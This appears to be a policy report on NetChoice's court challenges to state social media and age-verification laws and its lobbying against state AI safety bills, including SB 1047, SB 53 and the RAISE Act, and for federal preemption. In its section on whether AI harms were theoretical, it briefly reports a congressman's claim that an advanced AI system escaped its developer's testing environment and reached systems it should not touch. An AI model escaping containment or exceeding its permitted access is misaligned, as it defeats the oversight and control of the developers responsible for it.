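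Mississippi requires parental consent before children create accounts on some social media sites, and makes companies limit the harmful content that minors see. NetChoice won a preliminary injunction against the law, but the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction in an unsigned order, as Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Asks SCOTUS to Pause Mississippi Online Age Gate Law* (2025) reports. In August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to restore it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it, but he wrote that, under the Court's existing precedents, "the Mississippi law is likely unconstitutional".

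NetChoice quotes that sentence often, with good reason, but Kavanaugh was speaking only for himself. Mississippi has meanwhile been free to enforce the law.

### The Ohio ruling

Ohio requires verifiable parental consent before a child under 16 can create a social media account. Fines start at up to $1,000 a day and can reach $10,000 a day after three months. On 18 June 2026, the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to reverse the permanent injunction against the law. The three judges wrote separately, and no two of them agreed that the law satisfies the First Amendment.

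Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, accepted much of NetChoice's case. He found that the law burdens the platforms' speech and is content-based, because it tells officials to consider a site's subject matter and its use of celebrities who appeal to children, and exempts some comment sections on established news sites. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, but thought the law passed. He reasoned that the harm came from children using social media unsupervised, so involving a parent addressed it directly and imposed only a "marginal burden".

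Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied but did not decide the question. She ruled for Ohio because NetChoice had not shown how the law worked across its full range of applications, as *Moody* requires.

Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied, but thought the law plainly failed it. He argued that once a parent consents, the child can scroll for seven hours a day without further supervision, and that a company taking consent by telephone can't know whether the caller is the parent. The Supreme Court had raised similar objections in *Brown*, where a child could play a violent game if a parent bought it. Ritz added that if Ohio was worried about unfair contracts, it could have banned the unfair terms.

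Ritz has the better argument on how well the law fits its purpose. Clay's reasoning depends on parents continuing to supervise their children, which the law does not require. Clay could reply that a parent who knows about an account is more likely to monitor it. That seems plausible, but strict scrutiny normally requires more. Calvert also thinks the Supreme Court should overturn the ruling (*Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, 2026).

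Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice may not argue on behalf of children. Its members profit from the attention that Ohio wants to limit, and one study estimated that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18. Ritz answered with *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers even though she wanted to sell them beer. He thought the answer depended on whether the companies would argue effectively for children's right to use their sites. The Fifth Circuit had already let NetChoice assert users' rights in the Mississippi case, and a disagreement between appeals courts gives the Supreme Court more reason to take up the issue.

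In a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, Masnick objected to the ruling's account of the facts, accusing the court of using "cherry-picked, out-of-context horror stories" about social media. The criticism is partly fair to Clay, who mentions social media's benefits and the limits of the research only briefly, but unfair to Batchelder, who sets out the conflicting studies in detail.

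Masnick also blames the internet industry. Most companies stayed out of *Paxton* because, he says, they did not want to defend the First Amendment for porn sites, and he thinks this mistake helped age checks spread to other websites. But a brief from Google or Meta might not have changed the six-to-three decision, and Clay cited *Paxton* in rejecting Ohio's request for the most lenient constitutional test. Masnick's criticism of the companies' strategy is more persuasive, because they left others to defend a principle that they now need.

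The Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in early August, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). NetChoice argued in its *Motion to Stay Mandate* (2026) that the Supreme Court would probably take the case and reverse. On 17 August the Sixth Circuit put its ruling on hold, on condition that NetChoice file a petition within ninety days of the final judgment. MediaPost still described the petition as "upcoming" in late October, and by early December there was no public report that NetChoice had filed it or that the Supreme Court had acted.

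### Where the laws stand

NetChoice suffered another loss on 15 October 2026, when a unanimous Eleventh Circuit panel rejected its challenge to a Georgia law. The panel found that NetChoice had not provided even a full list of its own members that the law covers. NetChoice named Reddit, YouTube and several others, but no covered site that hosts unprotected speech, so the judges had nothing to weigh against the law's unconstitutional applications. The same court had skipped this comparison in *Moody*. "We've learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way," Judge Kevin Newsom wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

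Ritz would probably have decided this part of the case differently. In the Ohio case, he thought a long list of websites was unnecessary because the law required the same thing of all of them. Georgia's age checks also apply to every covered platform, so the two approaches can produce opposite results on very similar laws.

| State | Main requirement | Latest ruling | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
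| Arkansas (2023 law) | Age checks and parental consent | Permanent injunction, March 2025 | No |
| California (design code) | Age estimation, privacy and design duties | Injunction narrowed, March 2026 | Partly blocked; enforcement of the rest uncertain |
| Florida | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit for the state, October 2026 | Yes |
| Georgia | Age checks for all; parental consent under 16 | Injunction overturned, October 2026 | State may enforce it |
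| Louisiana | Age checks and parental consent | Permanent injunction, December 2025; on appeal | No |
| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court refused to block it, August 2025 | Yes |
| Nebraska | Age checks, parental consent and a monitoring dashboard | Preliminary injunction, June 2026 | Dashboard rule only |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Sixth Circuit for the state, June 2026; ruling on hold | No, when last reported |
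| Tennessee | Parental consent for most minors | Denial of an injunction thrown out, 2026 | Yes, pending a new decision |
| Virginia | One-hour daily limit under 16 unless a parent changes it | Preliminary injunction, February 2026; on appeal | No |

NetChoice has usually won before trial judges, while several appeals courts have recently sided with the states. In one exception, according to NetChoice, the Fifth Circuit in 2026 kept the central part of Texas's SCOPE Act blocked.

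The Nebraska case may point to a legally safer option for states. The judge blocked age checks and parental consent but allowed a rule requiring platforms to give parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). A dashboard leaves the child's account open and gives the parent continuing oversight, which Ohio's one-time consent does not provide. But it also exposes a teenager's private messages.

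### Warning labels

Some states have passed laws that let minors keep their accounts but require platforms to warn them about the risks. Colorado's law requires notices about social media's effects on young people's health, including one after a minor has used a platform for an hour. NetChoice argued that the notices were compelled speech, and a federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025. NetChoice's challenges to warning-label laws in Minnesota, California and New York are still pending.

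These cases may depend on the wording of each label. States want courts to apply the looser test for factual disclosures. California's label describes social media as "associated with" significant mental health harms and not proven safe for young users. Ohio's evidence supports the first claim, at least for heavy use. But an accurate statement can still mislead, and many readers will take "associated with" to mean "causes". NetChoice can also cite the Surgeon General's acknowledgment that social media benefits some young people. California's label mentions those benefits, which makes it easier to defend than one that lists only harms.

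Even if a warning label is accurate, a state may have trouble explaining why the platform has to deliver it, since the state could run its own advertisements, as governments do about smoking. The state's best answer is that a warning works better when a child sees it while using the product, but it would need evidence about warnings to support that, separate from any evidence about social media.

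### New York and Vermont

The two lawsuits NetChoice filed on 24 November 2026 bring these disputes to a new appeals court. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent and limits overnight notifications. It resembles California's SB 976, and NetChoice will face the same problem if it does not explain how each member's algorithm works. New York also needs a way to tell minors from adults, so the case will revive the argument about identification.

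If the duty of care in Vermont's design code makes companies decide which posts are bad for children, it may share the flaw that led a court to block California's reporting requirement. NetChoice can also cite the vagueness ruling in the California case if companies cannot tell what the duty requires. Appeals from Vermont go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on feeds or design codes, or the Sixth on whether NetChoice may assert children's rights.

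## SB 1047, state AI laws and federal preemption

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. NetChoice and other industry groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did so on 29 September. NetChoice has since used similar arguments against other state AI bills while asking Congress for a single national law.

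### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some modified versions whose further training cost more than $10 million.

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

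The state attorney general would have received the safety plans and enforced the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, the attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

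### The coalition letter

In August 2024, NetChoice and seven other groups, including TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047 (NetChoice, 2024). Only organizations signed the letter, so it is evidence of NetChoice's position but not of anything Marchese said.

The signers mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control" what people do with their products, and they wanted laws that punished people who misuse AI. But reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law, doesn't require complete control. Punishment is also a poor remedy for a mass-casualty attack, because it comes too late and may not deter the attacker. Wiener replied that large AI companies had already promised to do the safety testing the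 bill called for.

The signers also called the bill's definitions vague. The $100 million threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute", and they pointed out that large customers negotiate private discounts. This is a minor problem, since the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate and the exact figure would matter only for models near the threshold. Their stronger complaint was that a state agency could later revise the definition of a covered model. A company planning a model two years ahead could not be sure which computing threshold would apply, although the $100 million minimum would remain.

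Finally, they predicted that compliance costs and uncertainty would drive investment out of California. They gave no estimate of the loss, and the bill's training-cost threshold exempted nearly all startups.

Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly overlapped with the letter's. He agreed that the state should look at how people use AI, and criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". But he worried that a law limited to the largest models would give the public a "false sense of security", which is an argument for regulating more models. In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

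### Whether the harms were theoretical

NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties, and it appears that nobody has since. They also cited research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. This was a weak argument against SB 1047, since a model can help someone build a weapon without learning anything new on its own.

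Evidence since then has made the harms look more plausible. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

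None of these events caused a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. Anthropic's safeguards were a precaution, and the hackers broke into only a few of their targets. Still, the events involved the dangers the bill was written to address. Given the record in 2024, it was fair to call those dangers "theoretical," but that was a poor argument for doing nothing about them, because legislators don't usually wait for a disaster before requiring precautions against a plausible one.

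NetChoice now describes some of these dangers differently. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July 2026, NetChoice (2026) asked for legal protection for companies that build guardrails against "severe risks and objective harms", and gave dangerous materials and cyberattacks as examples. That is compatible with opposing SB 1047, because a company can accept that a risk is real and still prefer voluntary safeguards. But in October 2025 NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, asked the White House to rescind and revise the best-known voluntary safeguards, the safety commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden. Hedger (2025) argued in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that the commitments' vague wording invited states to legislate on the same subjects.

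### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", and Anthropic endorsed it. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but they need not hire auditors, and the law does not impose SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

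Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. On the same day NetChoice sent him a letter asking him to veto five other bills, as the Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) reports. In the letter Lilly called SB 1047 "burdensome" and described two of the five, AB 1064 (the children's chatbot bill) and SB 7 (on employers' use of AI), as "more of the same". He cited an estimate from California's chamber of commerce that SB 7 would cost businesses between $524 million and $1 billion a year. Newsom vetoed both bills.

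SB 53 was not on Lilly's list, but another trade group, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), had specifically asked Newsom in August to veto it. NetChoice may have stayed silent because it found the narrower bill tolerable, or because it was too late to object.

NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill similar to SB 1047. It signed a coalition letter to legislators, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, and then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Much of its argument repeated the case against SB 1047. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) compared AI developers to carmakers, who are not held liable when a driver speeds. The comparison omits that carmakers are liable for defective brakes and must meet safety standards before they sell a car.

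Hedger also made a constitutional argument that requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" compelled speech, as the reports in California's design code had. This could become a serious argument against SB 53 too. But the design code made companies judge which lawful content was harmful, while a frontier developer mostly describes its own testing and security, which is closer to an ordinary product disclosure.

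Supporters denied that the RAISE Act was heavy-handed. A letter from parents published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) said it relied on "transparency rather than prescriptive mandates" and created no new bureaucracy. The National Law Review noted that it had no shutdown requirement. NetChoice asked for a veto, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Developers must publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The changes brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which Hochul's proposed text had copied almost word for word, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

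### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risks. It required companies using AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", and also put duties on developers. Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, but his company xAI sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026.

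NetChoice applauded the suit and later described xAI as one of its members. Hedger accused Colorado of replacing "editorial choice" with government regulation. NetChoice's statement extended *Moody v. NetChoice* to "every stage of AI development", which goes far beyond what the Supreme Court decided about two social media feeds. Using software to rank job applicants is not much like editing a newspaper, and Hedger himself had told the White House that existing civil rights laws already forbid biased decisions made with AI. He had a better point about Colorado's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, because xAI could argue that the state was imposing its own view of fairness.

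NetChoice also argued that Colorado was regulating developers outside its borders. This argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting trade between states. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI considered it meritless against the main state AI laws. His *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) explains that under the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), state laws that affect business elsewhere are generally valid unless they deliberately favor local businesses. An older test still lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but courts rarely second-guess a legislature about the benefits of a safety law.

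No court decided xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the parties then asked the judge to suspend the case because Colorado might replace the law. On 27 April the judge approved an arrangement that protected companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado then passed a replacement, SB 189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes SB 189 for exempting many industries and giving individuals no right to sue. The lawsuit probably helped weaken the law, but it gave NetChoice no precedent to use elsewhere.

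NetChoice does not appear to have filed a lawsuit against any law aimed at AI models or chatbots. It has lobbied against such laws instead. In April 2026, for example, NetChoice (2026) told Minnesota senators that a chatbot liability bill was vulnerable under the First Amendment. It has also signed a friend-of-the-court brief in a copyright dispute involving OpenAI, according to CCIA (2025).

### Fifty rulebooks or one

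NetChoice would rather have Congress override state AI laws (federal preemption) than fight them one at a time. It usually argues that a "50-state patchwork" would be unmanageable, especially for small companies. When it backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, NetChoice cited reports that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI regulations that year.

That figure counts proposals, most of which never become law. The laws on frontier models have also become more alike, with New York borrowing from California. Hedger warns that compliance takes up 45% of startups' technology costs in Europe, a figure from a report by Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a NetChoice member. He made a stronger argument to the FTC, which was that if attorneys general with opposite politics enforce subjective standards such as fairness, a company could break one state's law by obeying another's,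 and no amount of spending on compliance would solve the problem.

Congress has so far been unwilling to preempt state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Hung (2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* but thinks the pressure to centralize authority has persisted. An attempt to put similar language into the annual defense bill also failed.

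President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

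NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* announced that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules". The order could not do this because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, an executive order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorized, so companies must keep obeying state laws until a court blocks them. EPIC has made the same argument against each federal attempt at preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

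In its July comments on the FTC's draft policy, NetChoice warned that the policy would not be binding and that the statute behind it does not expressly preempt state law. A company relying on the policy could face federal scrutiny for obeying a state law and state penalties for breaking that law. NetChoice noted that even the Justice Department had avoided preemption arguments in Colorado. It also told the FTC that "accuracy" was not an enforceable standard for AI and that the First Amendment limits federal agencies as much as states. This position was consistent with its objection to AB 1064, and it meant criticizing an administration whose AI policy NetChoice strongly supports. NetChoice asked the FTC to recommend a preemption statute to Congress instead.

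### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

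| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Published June 2026 |
| Main coverage | Models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk |
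| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million per day |

NetChoice called the draft "a great start", though it objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to rules on sharing data. In 2024 it had said SB 1047's fundamental problem was that it regulated development, which this draft also does. Hedger said the draft differs because it punishes people who abuse AI and does not impose "unfair liability" on developers. The difference is real, but NetChoice evidently finds rules on development easier to accept when they are federal and displace state rules.

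The draft would also leave in place much of what NetChoice dislikes. It does not preempt laws on the use or deployment of AI, so states could probably still regulate children's chatbots and automated hiring.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

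Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites Reuters reporting that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The design requirement resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but SB 1047 gave no official a general power to approve models before release. Under this bill, NetChoice would get federal preemption but would have to accept stricter rules than those in SB 1047, which it had helped to defeat.

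The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any still pending will expire in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state laws to remain varied but think the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

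### The case for leaving it to the states

Opponents of preemption argue that states are the only governments that have regulated advanced AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former congressman, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". He called states a backstop that has protected families while Congress stalled. A coalition letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, calls parts of the draft worthwhile but says Congress could pass them without banning state regulation. The EFF, which has supported NetChoice in court on age verification, opposes it on preemption and warns Congress against letting "a few, deep-pocketed companies" set their own rules.

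This argument was very strong against the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state laws and put almost nothing in their place. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because federal audits would go further than SB 53. Carson's point about the ceiling still applies, because AI has changed a great deal in the two years since SB 1047, and states could not regulate development in response to a new danger that appeared during a three-year ban. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states add to it, but companies would then still face different rules in different states, which NetChoice wants to end.

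### The White House offer

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that in June 2026 the White House offered Congress a deal that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of real people, and federal age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text, and free speech groups objected.

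The deal would give NetChoice the preemption it has sought since 2025, but it would also require the age checks NetChoice has spent years fighting in court. Among its members, AI developers would gain most from the pause in state laws, while social media companies would have to check their users' ages. The pause would last three years, but the age checks might continue after it ends.

NetChoice does not appear to have responded publicly to the offer. Its earlier statement on the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would require age checks for AI tools, is the best guide to its likely answer. Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, called the bill the "same unlawful identity mandate framework" that NetChoice had beaten in the states. NetChoice could make the same First Amendment argument against a federal age-verification law, but after *Paxton* it might lose, and the law would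 then apply in every state.
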